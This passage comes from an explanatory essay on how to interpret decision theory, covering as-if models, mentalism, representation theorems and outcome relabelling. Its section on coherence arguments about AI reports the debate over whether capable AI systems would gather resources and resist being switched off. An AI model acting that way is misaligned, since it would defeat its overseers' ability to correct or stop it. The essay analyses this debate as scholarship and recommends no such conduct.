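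Two different procedures can also agree on many choices and differ on others. In the *priority heuristic*, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues proposed in 2006, people choose without using utilities. If one option's average payment is at least twice the other's, they take that option. Otherwise, they compare the worst outcomes and take the option with the better one if the difference is at least a tenth of the largest prize. If the difference is smaller, they compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes, then the best outcomes, and finally the probabilities of the best.

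Someone using this heuristic takes $30 over an even chance of $100, because the worst outcomes differ by more than $10. The square-root agent does too, and the two also agree at any lower chance of $100. If the chance rises to 58 per cent, the gamble's average payment is $58, which is less than twice $30, so the heuristic still selects the $30. The square-root agent switches to the gamble, because 0.58 is higher than the 0.55 it assigns to $30.

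*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) cites a compromise from the decision theorist Peter Wakker. He accepts Friedman's argument if the aim is only to predict a fixed and limited range of choices. For unforeseen uses, he prefers models whose internal steps match the processes that produce the choices. This seems right, because although past success is a good reason to expect more success with similar choices, we often need to know something about the mechanism to judge which new choices are similar.

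### Accepting an axiom and obeying it

Friedman and Savage had little direct evidence about how people choose under risk. In a second paper in 1952, they argued that the axioms provide indirect evidence. They said that readers who consider an axiom such as independence will find it appealing and agree that they would not deliberately violate it. Friedman and Savage took this as some reason to believe that people don't flagrantly violate it in practice.

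Starmer objects that "I would not deliberately break this rule" is a judgement about how to choose, and it doesn't follow that the person's choices obey the rule. The argument works only with the further premise that people rarely act against principles they accept. Friedman and Savage could have defended that premise with a theory of how the mind turns principles into choices, but they would have had to give up their view that mental processes are irrelevant. Thought experiments give the premise little support, because someone who has just accepted a principle will tend to imagine obeying it.

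That leaves observation, and Starmer's best counterexample is Savage himself. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices like these:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- An 11 per cent chance of $500,000, or a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, with nothing otherwise.

Many people, including Savage when he first saw the problem, take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. But no utility function fits both answers. Give nothing a utility of 0 and $2.5 million a utility of 1, and let k be the utility of $500,000. The first answer requires k to be more than 0.10 + 0.89k, so 0.11k must be more than 0.10. The second requires 0.11k to be less than 0.10. Savage had violated independence, which he considered a requirement of rationality.

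Allais argued that rationality doesn't require independence, so Starmer adds an example in which people violate a principle that hardly anyone rejects, namely that rewording the options should not change the choice. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72 per cent preferred the certain option. Another group read the same options in terms of deaths, and only 22 per cent preferred the certain option, now described as 400 people dying.

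Markets may correct people's choices in a way that questionnaires don't. People typically demand much more to give up a good than they would pay to acquire it, but in experiments the gap shrinks over repeated auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The best policy in such an auction is to bid one's true valuation, and people who bid anything else miss worthwhile trades. Starmer accepts that such a process could bring behaviour into line with appealing principles, but sees little direct evidence that markets bring it into line with expected utility theory in general. If they do, the as-if claim should hold best for experienced traders who get quick feedback, and less well for people making rare decisions.

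### Economics without psychology

Friedman and Savage argued that economists could ignore mental processes when testing a theory. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, go further and exclude mental processes from what the theory means. Dietrich and List attribute three claims to them: only evidence about choices can test an economic theory, two theories that imply the same choices have the same content, and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. This position is a strong form of *behaviourism* about utility, the view that utilities only describe an agent's preferences, understood as dispositions to choose.

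They criticised neuroeconomics, which uses measurements of brain activity to study economic decisions. They objected to using brain data to refute economic models, because if a model contains no claims about the brain, no fact about the brain can contradict it. A commentary on Econlib (2006) considers this the best part of their case and compares it to dismissing a study of cats offered as disproof of a theorem about prime numbers. They did not object to every use of psychology. The economics blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes them as saying that economists commonly draw on psychology for inspiration and take account of experiments that challenge a model's assumptions about behaviour.

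This argument succeeds if theories of choice have no psychological content. Dietrich and List think these theories have plenty, and defend *mentalism*, the view that preferences and utilities are real mental states that help to explain choices. They argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Economists could likewise rely entirely on choices as evidence and still use them to learn about preferences, as the phrase "revealed preference" suggests. Dietrich and List also see no reason to limit the evidence to choices permanently, since physicists have often found ways to detect things that earlier generations could only postulate. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because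 parts of its content can't be revealed by any general choice procedure.

Their positive argument is an analogy between preferences and electrons. Nobody sees an electron directly, but physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. The best theories of choice require preferences and beliefs in the same way. If economics is a normal science, economists should treat these as real unless they have a particular reason to doubt the theories.

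Dietrich and List use *functionalism* to answer an objection a behaviourist might make, that the theory contains only a mathematical ranking, which needn't describe anything in the mind. Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does for the agent, whatever it is made of. A preference is whatever plays the role of directing action, so a theory that contains something with this role already contains preferences. For example, we can explain why a cat walks into the kitchen as its owner prepares food by its desire to eat and its belief that there is food there. If the food moves to the living room, we can easily revise our prediction, but we would have no idea how to revise a description of the cat's neurons. Dietrich and List therefore agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that neuroscience should not replace economics, but they argue that this supports leaving the brain out of economics rather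 than the mind.

Dietrich and List also use an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show that the dispute matters in practice. A dinner guest who would choose the largest apple at home takes the medium one when the host offers three sizes. If the large apple has gone, the guest takes the small one. No single ranking of the three sizes fits both choices. The guest may follow a rule against taking the largest, want the host's approval, or rank each apple together with the apples left behind. Some of these hypotheses will predict different choices when nobody is watching, but others may predict the same choices in every situation and differ only in what is going on in the guest's mind. Gul and Pesendorfer count hypotheses that differ only in this way as the same theory, while Dietrich and List see the difference as a reason to ask the guest. The problem is larger still if, as the philosopher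 Lyle Zynda has argued, quite different accounts of an agent's beliefs and desires can fit the same preferences.

### Are all models of choice as-if models?

Ivan Moscati, an economist who studies the history and philosophy of decision theory, argues that researchers disagree about what produces choices, whereas physicists agree that electrons exist. Choices come from utilities in Bernoulli's version of expected utility theory and from preferences in von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Gigerenzer explains choices by heuristics, and psychologists outside decision theory appeal to intelligence, personality and mood. If we believed in whatever each respectable theory posits, we would have to accept incompatible accounts of the same decision. Moscati concludes that all current models of choice are best understood as as-if models, including those that their supporters describe as psychologically realistic.

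His main argument is that the models require too much computation. For each option, an agent that literally followed Bernoulli's theory would imagine every outcome, measure how satisfying it would be on a scale with meaningful distances, multiply each number by a probability, and add up the results. Psychologists have found that people struggle with much easier arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman's theory of 1992 fits many choices that expected utility theory doesn't, but it requires even more work, because the agent has to weight the probabilities before multiplying and adding. It is also odd for an agent to do the weighting itself, because an agent that treats a probability of 0.5 as 0.25 must know that the probability is 0.5 and yet act on the wrong number.

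Even heuristics, which are meant to avoid this problem, require some calculation. Before using the priority heuristic, people have to check whether one option's average payment is twice the other's. In the example above, they have to notice that a 58 per cent chance of $100 is worth $58 on average and that twice $30 is $60. They then have to compare a difference between outcomes with a tenth of the largest prize. Moscati admits that these tasks are easier than Bernoulli's, but doubts that people perform them each time they choose. Very simple rules, such as always avoiding the worst possible outcome, are more believable but don't predict choices well.

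Moscati extends the argument to preferences. To choose the highest-ranked option, an agent needs a ranking that is complete, transitive and reasonably stable. But people are often undecided. They seem to be more cautious when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars, and their apparent preferences can change depending on how they are asked. So Moscati thinks that the orderly preferences in the theory, like utilities, are the theorist's construction.

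Defenders of these models can reply that the calculations take place unconsciously. According to Moscati, this is just a more convoluted way of saying that the models are as-if models. We can't observe unconscious calculations by introspection, so the only support for them is that they fit the agent's choices. An as-if model has the same support without claiming that the calculations exist. He thinks it is clearer to say that the calculations take place in the decision theorist's conscious mind.

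This reply overlooks possible evidence other than introspection and choices. Linguists accept mental processes that nobody can introspect. Dietrich and List mention Noam Chomsky's argument that children seem to have an innate capacity for processing language, because they never make certain grammatical mistakes that we would expect if they merely learned responses to stimuli. Response times, patterns of error, and measurements inside a brain or an AI model could similarly favour one unconscious procedure over another. Moscati's conclusion is more convincing about models that have no such evidence behind them. He presents it as a judgement about the current state of decision theory, and allows that a realistic interpretation may later become the most plausible one.

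Unlike behaviourists, Moscati thinks economists need psychological concepts, partly because they have to reason about how a choice would change if the agent's preferences were different. Under his position, which he calls *as-if mentalism*, theorists may explain choices in terms of utilities and preferences without claiming that these exist in anyone's head. In his view, a fictional mechanism can explain choices if it organises what we know, accounts for observed choices and suggests ways to influence new ones. The last condition is the hardest for a fiction to meet, because trying to influence someone changes the conditions under which they choose. As with the shaded tree, a model that has only fitted past behaviour may then fail.

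### Coffee, tea and reasons

Most philosophers who favour mentalism want decision theory to explain actions as people ordinarily do, by what a person wants and believes. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, shares that aim but argues that behaviourism serves it better.

In Thoma's example, a flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available each time. The everyday explanation is that she prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. A decision-theoretic model can't use just the outcomes "coffee" and "tea", because she seems to prefer each to the other. The preferences in the model must be between much more detailed outcomes, such as "coffee, with a meeting later, when there is plenty of time and enough left for the flatmate".

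Such a preference explains very little by itself. Thoma imagines asking a child why she swapped one picture card for another, and hearing "because I preferred it". We still don't know what she liked about the card. Listing all its features wouldn't help, because we wouldn't know which ones she chose it for and which she put up with. Everyday explanations identify the feature that mattered, such as taste or a calming effect, and a desire for that feature can explain many other choices.

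We can often infer an agent's underlying desires from a pattern of choices, and Thoma argues that we can do so without treating her detailed preferences as mental states. Even if they were mental states, they wouldn't explain choices that went against them, and when she acted on them, her choices would be just as good a guide to her underlying desires. This argument challenges Dietrich and List, who appeal to functionalism and count the theory's preferences as mental because they play the role of desires in everyday explanation. Thoma denies that they play this role.

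Mentalism also restricts the theory to fewer agents. A half-awake person may make coffee thinking only of its taste, without forming an attitude to the full situation. Her choices can still be consistent and sensible if she would have stopped herself on the day of a meeting. That consistency might come from learning or evolution rather than from mentally weighing every consideration. Researchers have applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons, which presumably decide differently from people, and a behaviourist can use the same theory for all three.

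Thoma's argument applies to the preferences in standard models, and she doesn't deny that people have desires of different strengths. The objection about detail would have less force against a model that predicted choices by adding up separate values for taste, calm and punctuality. A researcher would still need evidence that those values correspond to anything in the agent's mind.

### What changes for explanation

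Suppose someone asks why Ruth took the $30, and we answer that it had a higher utility for her than the coin toss. If utility only summarises preference, we have said that she chose the $30 because she ranks it above the toss. If preference is also only a disposition to choose, we have said that she chose it because she is disposed to choose it, which doesn't explain her choice.

A behaviourist can still offer a different kind of explanation, by showing how one choice fits with others. Thoma quotes the economist Ian Little, who in 1949 compared the theory to a map of England. The map contains nothing that isn't in the terrain, but it helps us understand how the parts fit together. Similarly, a few utilities might summarise hundreds of Ruth's choices and predict hundreds more. If her friends are surprised that she took the $30, they may be less so once they learn that she always takes the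 safe option when the stakes are similar, though they still won't know why she is cautious.

A mentalist can try to explain why Ruth took the $30, and different explanations lead to different predictions. If she took it because money matters less to her the more she has, as Bernoulli supposed, she should become more willing to take risks if she inherits a fortune. If she followed the priority heuristic, the inheritance should make no difference, because the heuristic ignores her wealth. Under as-if mentalism, we can tell either story if it fits her choices so far. To predict what she would choose after the inheritance, we would need to know which story is closer to the truth, or to have seen what similar people did when they became rich.

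### What changes for advice

The theory can also tell people how to choose. On a behaviourist reading, the advice to "maximise expected utility" amounts to "keep your preferences consistent" rather than "increase some quantity". Anyone who satisfies the axioms already maximises expected utility, because that is how we define their utilities.

Savage's response to Allais's problem shows how such advice works. After noticing that his answers were inconsistent, he looked for what the options in each choice had in common. In the first choice, both options have an 89 per cent chance of $500,000. In the second, both have an 89 per cent chance of nothing. Under independence, these shared parts should not affect his answers, so both choices came down to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 or a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Starmer quotes him as then consulting his "purely personal taste". He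 preferred the chance of $500,000, so he kept his first answer and reversed his second. The theory required him to change one answer but did not determine which, so someone else could have kept the second and reversed the first.

He could also have avoided the inconsistency by describing the outcomes differently. Winning nothing after refusing a certain $500,000 might be worse than simply winning nothing. If so, both of his original answers could be correct. The advice therefore depends on which differences between outcomes count, and we can't determine that from choices alone. Even Thoma accepts that the description of the options must agree with what the agent believes about them, though she considers this a small concession to mentalism.

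A mentalist could give more ambitious advice. Suppose Ruth makes the same choices as the square-root agent but gets equal satisfaction from every dollar. If her real utility is her satisfaction, the coin toss offers more of it on average than the $30, so the mentalist might tell her she was wrong to refuse the toss. But her choices violate none of the axioms. The representation theorem shows only that she maximises the expected value of *some* function, which need not be her satisfaction. The mentalist would need a separate argument that she should maximise her average satisfaction rather than give extra weight to the bad outcomes.

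This helps to explain why one might interpret the theory differently for different purposes, as the philosopher Okasha (2015) recommends in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. He argues that mentalism is preferable for describing how people choose, but that normative uses of the theory require behaviourism. If utilities only represent preferences, the case for maximising expected utility is the case for the axioms. The drawback is that the resulting advice doesn't cover which outcomes are worth wanting. Someone who consistently preferred less money to more would be following it, even if they disliked the result every time.

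## How many utility functions fit the same choices

The proof that an agent's utility function is unique, apart from its zero and unit, compares only functions used in the same formula, probability times utility. If we allow other formulas, very different numbers can fit the same choices, and they seem to attribute different beliefs and desires to the agent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about a mind from its choices. A separate problem arises if we can redescribe the outcomes after seeing what the agent did. Any behaviour will then fit some utility function, so the claim that the agent acts as if maximising expected utility excludes nothing, even for a strict behaviourist.

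### Beliefs on another scale

The square-root agent finds $9 exactly as good as a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise. We inferred from this that its probability of rain is 0.3. Zynda (2000) pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that such preferences are also consistent with beliefs that don't obey the laws of probability.

In his example, we multiply every probability by 9 and add 1. Certainty becomes 10, rain becomes 3.7 and no rain becomes 7.3. These can't be probabilities, even on a scale that runs up to 10, because the beliefs in rain and no rain add up to 11. We then change the formula to match. For each event, we multiply the belief by the utility of the outcome and subtract that utility. The ticket scores

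(3.7 × 1 − 1) + (7.3 × 0 − 0) = 2.7

The sure $9 has a utility of 0.3 whatever the weather, so it scores

(3.7 × 0.3 − 0.3) + (7.3 × 0.3 − 0.3) = 0.81 + 1.89 = 2.7

The agent is indifferent, as before. Since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, each option's score is nine times its expected utility, so the ranking of all options is unchanged.

Zynda concluded that an agent we can represent as having probabilities doesn't necessarily have them. We would need a further argument to defend the usual representation as the true one, such as an appeal to its simplicity. Without one, we would have to accept that the exact numbers don't describe anything in the agent.

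One possible reply is that 9p + 1 is just p on another scale, as Fahrenheit is another scale for Celsius. Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* supports this reply and tries to establish how far it goes. He compares beliefs to lengths. A one-metre plank and a two-metre plank are three metres long when laid end to end. We could instead record each length as 10 raised to the power of its length in metres, so the planks would measure 10 and 100, and 1,000 together. We would have to multiply lengths where we used to add them, and rewrite the law that relates a spring's stretch to the force on it, but springs would behave the same.

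We can do the same with beliefs. If we replace each probability p with 10ᵖ, then instead of adding up probability times utility, we have to raise each belief to the power of its outcome's utility and multiply the results. The belief in rain is then about 2, and the ticket and the $9 both score about 2.

### Different beliefs behind the same bets

Other alternatives are harder to dismiss as notation. Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain is 0.6, twice as high as the square-root agent does, but money is worth only half as much to them when it rains, perhaps because they stay in and can't spend it. When it is dry, money is worth 1.75 times as much to them as to the square-root agent. The expected utility of the ticket is

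0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3

and that of the sure $9 is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.75 × 0.3 = 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.3

This person and the square-root agent make the same choices among all bets on the weather, although one expects rain and the other expects it to stay dry. Halving the utility of everything the agent might receive in a state offsets doubling that state's probability. Utilities that vary with the state in this way are called *state-dependent*.

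Savage's theorem assigns the agent a single set of probabilities only because we assume that its utilities don't vary with the state. His postulates exclude some kinds of variation, since nobody who satisfies them could prefer tea to coffee in the rain and coffee to tea when it is dry. But the person in our example prefers more money to less in any weather, and makes exactly the same choices as someone whose utilities are constant. Their choices therefore satisfy every postulate, so we can't tell from them that the assumption is false.

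Rank-dependent utility also fits the same bets. The agent could be about 0.55 confident of rain but, being cautious about risk, square that number before using it, which gives about 0.3.

Under Elliott's criterion, a change is one of notation if we can translate beliefs and utilities separately, each by a fixed rule, without changing the preferences that any combination of them yields. Zynda's example passes, because 0.3 becomes 3.7 whatever the event is, and the utilities stay the same. State-dependent utilities fail, because the utility of $100 would have to change from 1 to 0.5 in the rain and from 1 to 1.75 when it is dry, and a fixed rule can't translate the same number in two ways. The rank-dependent agent has an attitude to risk, which has no counterpart in expected utility theory. At best, its confidence and caution together correspond to a probability, so a confidence of 0.55 doesn't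 mean the same thing as a probability of 0.3.

| Belief in rain, no rain | How to score an option | Score of the ticket and of the $9 | Change of notation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.7 | Add up belief × utility | 0.3 | (the usual form) |
| 3.7, 7.3 | Add up belief × utility − utility | 2.7 | Yes |
| 2.0, 5.0 | Multiply together the beliefs, each raised to the power of the utility | 2.0 | Yes |
| 0.55, 0.84 | Rank-dependent utility, squaring each belief | 0.3 | No |
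| 0.6, 0.4 | Add up belief × utility, with utilities that depend on the weather | 0.3 | No |

A behaviourist would say that all five rows have the same content, because they imply the same choices. Zynda suggested that the real features of a belief are at most those that all the representations share. Many philosophers have taken this to leave only the order of events from less to more likely. Elliott thinks this leaves out too much. Addition has a meaning in metres, even though the metre scale and the power-of-10 scale don't share it.

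Meacham and Weisberg (2010) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that there is also a practical need to know how *much* more likely a person thinks one thing is than another, beyond the order. If you had to choose which claim to stake a prize on, you would not hesitate between 2 + 2 being 4 and George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

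Elliott's criterion identifies the genuine rivals but doesn't determine which of them is true. Since they predict the same choice for every bet, the evidence would have to come from something other than betting. If the agent is surprised when it rains, for example, that is some reason to think the agent's probability for rain was 0.3 rather than 0.6.

### From preferences to minds

Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems can neither define degrees of belief and desire nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility, though philosophers have often hoped they could do both.

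Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he still chooses the actions that keep her safe. The theorem, applied to his preferences, yields the beliefs and desires he had before the blow. Meacham and Weisberg would say that anyone who denies that a mind could work like this is adding an assumption about how desires relate to preferences, which nothing in the theorem supports.

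If the assumption that people maximise expected utility is a factual claim, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could explain this by saying that they enjoy a bargain more than they mind the drive, but if we count every impulse and habit as part of a person's utility, utility is no longer the kind of desire we set out to measure. The weaker claim that people approximately maximise expected utility competes with rank-dependent utility and similar theories, which approximate people's choices better. One could also restrict the claim to people who satisfy all the axioms, but we have never met such people and have no evidence about their minds.

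The alternative is to define beliefs and utilities as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. No experiment could refute this definition, but it has the odd result that people who violate the axioms don't have beliefs or utilities in this sense, while everyone else maximises expected utility by definition, as on the behaviourist reading.

Similarly, the axioms alone don't justify maximising expected utility. Suppose Jones wants above all to drink the glass of whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. His preferences may still satisfy all the axioms, because they could be those of a puritan who maximises expected utility. So even if rational preferences must satisfy the axioms, it doesn't follow that Jones should act on his own desires. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the weaker claim, that people should choose *as if* they were maximising expected utility, only repeats the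 demand to satisfy the axioms, which we had already assumed. This weaker claim is enough for a behaviourist but not for a mentalist.

Suppose an interpreter knows every physical fact about a person, including how she is disposed to behave, but doesn't know what she thinks or what her words mean. The philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson hoped that decision theory would let this interpreter deduce her beliefs and desires. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem that might be used for this fails in at least one of three ways.

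Some theorems leave too much open for an interpreter to work out what a person believes. Richard Jeffrey's theory makes fairly modest demands on Karla's preferences, but those preferences determine only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. A probability of 0.6 and a utility of 2 have the same product as a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 3. So if Karla likes the idea of a successful career accompanied by snow in London, and the idea of one accompanied by snow in Copenhagen, the interpreter can't tell which she thinks is more likely. This also makes it harder to translate her language. Suppose she accepts a sentence if its probability is above 0.5. If one set of probabilities that fits her preferences gives two sentences 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the interpreter doesn't know which sentence she accepts. Davidson's method of translation assumes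 that most of the sentences a person accepts are true, so the interpreter can't use it without first knowing which sentences she accepts.

Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities, but it requires Karla to have preferences about acts that lead to the same outcome in every state of the world, including a meteorite strike that kills everyone. Hardly anyone has such preferences, and no real choice could reveal them.

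Other theorists start with more information than choices can supply. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla believes more strongly, but those facts are part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. The interpreter can offer her a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but it is hard to see how to offer her a choice between the two conditionals.

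Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't claim to have ruled out every possible theory, and their interpreter works under unusually strict conditions. An ordinary experimenter can ask Karla questions in a language they share. The experimenter can also tell her the probabilities in each lottery, which leaves only the utilities unknown, provided she believes the probabilities she is told.

### A utility function for any behaviour

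So far, every alternative has had to fit a definite set of preferences that satisfied the axioms. But Meacham and Weisberg remark that any option maximises expected utility for some choice of probabilities and utilities. With enough freedom in choosing them, the same is true of a lifetime of choices.

We can define an outcome as an entire history of the world, including everything the agent does. We can then assign a utility of 1 to the history that actually happens and 0 to every other history. Whatever the agent did, no other action would have had a higher utility. If chance affects what happens, we can instead assign 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it is disposed to act, and 0 to the rest. The agent's actual way of behaving then has an expected utility of 1, which is the highest possible.

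We can get the same result on a smaller scale by relabelling outcomes. If an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, we can treat "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" as different outcomes. The agent then prefers the first of these to B, B to C, and C to the second, which is not a cycle. We can remove any other cycle in the same way.

This kind of relabelling is sometimes reasonable. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) and *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) both explain this using John Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because choosing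 home over the mountains would be cowardly. If "at home, having been a coward" is a different outcome from "at home", his preferences are transitive and make sense.

Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has strong feelings about certain pairings. We can relabel his outcomes as easily as Maurice's, but it is hard to believe this makes him rational.

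Broome answered that we should distinguish outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In another version of his requirement, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but we must be indifferent between two of them if no difference between them justifies a preference. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, staying at home after refusing them is worse than simply staying at home, so Maurice may treat the two as different outcomes. A Fiat share bought when Volkswagen was also available pays the same as any other Fiat share, so Herb, who cares only about returns, must not treat it as a different outcome.

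This solution conflicts with the view, which many decision theorists share with David Hume, that no preference is irrational in isolation and that reason requires only that a person's preferences fit together. Broome argued that this view is unstable because transitivity permits any set of preferences unless we can say that some preferences are unjustified.

Broome's rule can also be hard to apply. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and that he would feel silly doing so after refusing to go and see some. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome, we must first decide whether it is reasonable for him to care about the alternative he refused, which is what we wanted the rule to settle. If Maurice's feelings count, it is not obvious why Herb's don't.

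James Dreier proposed asking Maurice to imagine the relabelled outcomes and say how he ranks them. If he doesn't care which alternative he turned down, his cycle really is irrational. Mamou objects that people's answers to such questions may not match their reasons for choosing as they did. Relabelling more outcomes also makes the theory depend more on preferences that choices can't directly reveal. For example, nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and "home when the alternative was Rome", because his alternative would then be mountaineering.

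If we only want to predict what Maurice will do, we can treat cowardice as a hypothesis without deciding whether he is rational. If he breaks an ankle, staying at home is no longer cowardly, so we would expect him to prefer it to mountaineering. The relabelling for Herb was designed to fit choices he had already made, and it gives us no other predictions.

### Coherence arguments about AI

AI safety researchers have argued about triviality because some of them use expected utility theory to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would tend to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because they would lead it to waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* that an agent that doesn't choose as though it had consistent utilities will sometimes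 get less of everything it wants than it could have had. On this view, we shouldn't expect to catch a system much more capable than us making such mistakes, so it should look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. People who accept these *coherence arguments* often go on to expect that the system will pursue some goal single-mindedly, gather resources and resist being switched off.

Rohin Shah's *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018) accepts that we will be able to describe such a system as maximising expected utility, but argues that we can't infer anything from this about what it will do. One example is a robot that just twitches. If we assign a utility of 1 to histories in which it twitches in exactly that way and 0 to all others, the robot maximises expected utility perfectly, yet it doesn't gather resources or resist being switched off.

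Shah's point also applies to the money pump. If outcomes are whole histories, a system that pays three pence to go from C to B to A and back to C may simply have wanted to go round the circle. We can say it wasted the money only if we already know that it wanted the money, or wanted A, B or C for their own sake.

So to predict that an AI system will pursue a goal, we need a further assumption, such as that its utilities depend on the state of the world rather than on its own movements, or that its utility function is simple. We may have good reasons to assume this, since people build AI systems to get things done and wouldn't buy a robot that only twitches. But these reasons come from how people design and train AI, not from the axioms. Katja Grace, another AI researcher, replied in 2021 that the coherence arguments still identify a pressure towards consistency, because a system that already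 has some goals and sometimes works against them can achieve more of what it wants by becoming more consistent. This seems right about systems that start with goals, but it doesn't apply to the twitching robot.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He argued that no theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to choose options that are worse by its own lights, although people in this debate often cite theorems as proof of this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes the axioms and doesn't show what happens to agents that violate them. Showing that violating an axiom makes an agent liable to such choices takes a separate argument, which Thornley thinks fails for the completeness axiom.

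We can see why from the version of Ruth whose preferences are incomplete. Suppose she has no preference between $30 and a 55 per cent chance of $100, and none between that chance and $29. If she starts with $30, she might exchange it for the gamble and then exchange the gamble for $29, which leaves her a dollar worse off. She can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up $30, she refuses the $29 and keeps the gamble. This policy never requires her to choose something she likes less than another available option, and it doesn't fill the gaps in her preferences. Thornley is interested in such agents partly because an AI system that had no preference between being switched off sooner or later might not give anything up to delay being switched off.

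John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences would still have a reason to complete them. Suppose that an agent has two utility functions and makes an exchange only if neither function counts it as a loss. It will face one of two exchanges, each with probability 0.5. The first would gain 3 on one function and lose 1 on the other, and the second would do the reverse. Without a prior commitment, the agent will refuse either exchange. If it commits in advance to accepting whichever one it is offered, it can expect to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on each function. An agent that takes every opportunity of this kind will end up acting as though it had a single utility function. To do so, it must be able to foresee the offers and commit in advance, so the strength of this pressure depends on the agent's circumstances. Even an agent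 with complete preferences might be maximising a function as strange as the twitching robot's.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Most agents we want to understand make mistakes, which adds another unknown. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat an agent's behaviour as the result of a *reward function*, which represents what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions, possibly badly. We observe only the behaviour, and many combinations of reward function and planner can produce it.

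For example, we could explain all of Ruth's choices in any of these ways:

- She plans perfectly, and what she wants is to make exactly the choices she makes.
- She plans as badly as possible, and what she wants is to avoid making those choices.
- She wants nothing, and her choices are reflexes.

We would normally reject such explanations as contrived and prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity doesn't help, at least if we measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the reward and the planner. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate Ruth's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three explanations above consists of that description plus a few extra lines, so they are all close to the shortest possible. The explanation we want must also separate her real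 desires from her biases, and this additional information will probably make the program longer.

People who drive across town to save $10 on groceries may love a bargain, or they may be wrongly treating $10 as a larger sum when the bill is small. If they would behave the same way in every situation under both explanations, we can't tell which is right by observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. For instance, we might assume that people who regret a choice after thinking it over probably made a mistake. Economists and psychologists who measure utilities also make such assumptions when they decide in advance how choices depend on utilities and how errors arise.

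### What gives the claim content

The as-if claim can exclude some choices only if we fix the outcomes before we see them, so that outcome A remains A whatever else is on offer. If we later add a detail such as cowardice or regret to an outcome, we have a new hypothesis that needs new evidence.

We also have to restrict the utility functions we consider. If every history has its own utility, each new choice introduces new numbers that we can set as we please. Suppose the outcomes are sums between $0 and $100, and the utility of x dollars is x/100 raised to some fixed power. One answer is then enough to determine the function. If an agent finds $25 exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing, the power must be ½, which gives us the square-root agent. This agent should then find $16 exactly as good as an even chance of $64 or nothing. If it would rather have $12 than that gamble, no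 function in this family fits both answers.

Finally, the function has to predict choices that we didn't use to find it, which is also how researchers test the utilities they fit to the choices of language models. It matters which new choices we pick. Consider an agent for whom every dollar has the same utility, but who squares the probability of the better prize, as in rank-dependent utility. We can't distinguish this agent from the square-root agent using lotteries that pay a single prize or nothing. For example, both value an even chance of $64 at $16. But if a lottery pays either $64 or $36 with equal probability, the square-root agent values it at $49, while the other values it at 0.25 × $64 + 0.75 × $36 = $43. Given a choice between this lottery and a sure $45, the square-root agent will take the lottery and the other will take the $45.

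## Questions that measure utility

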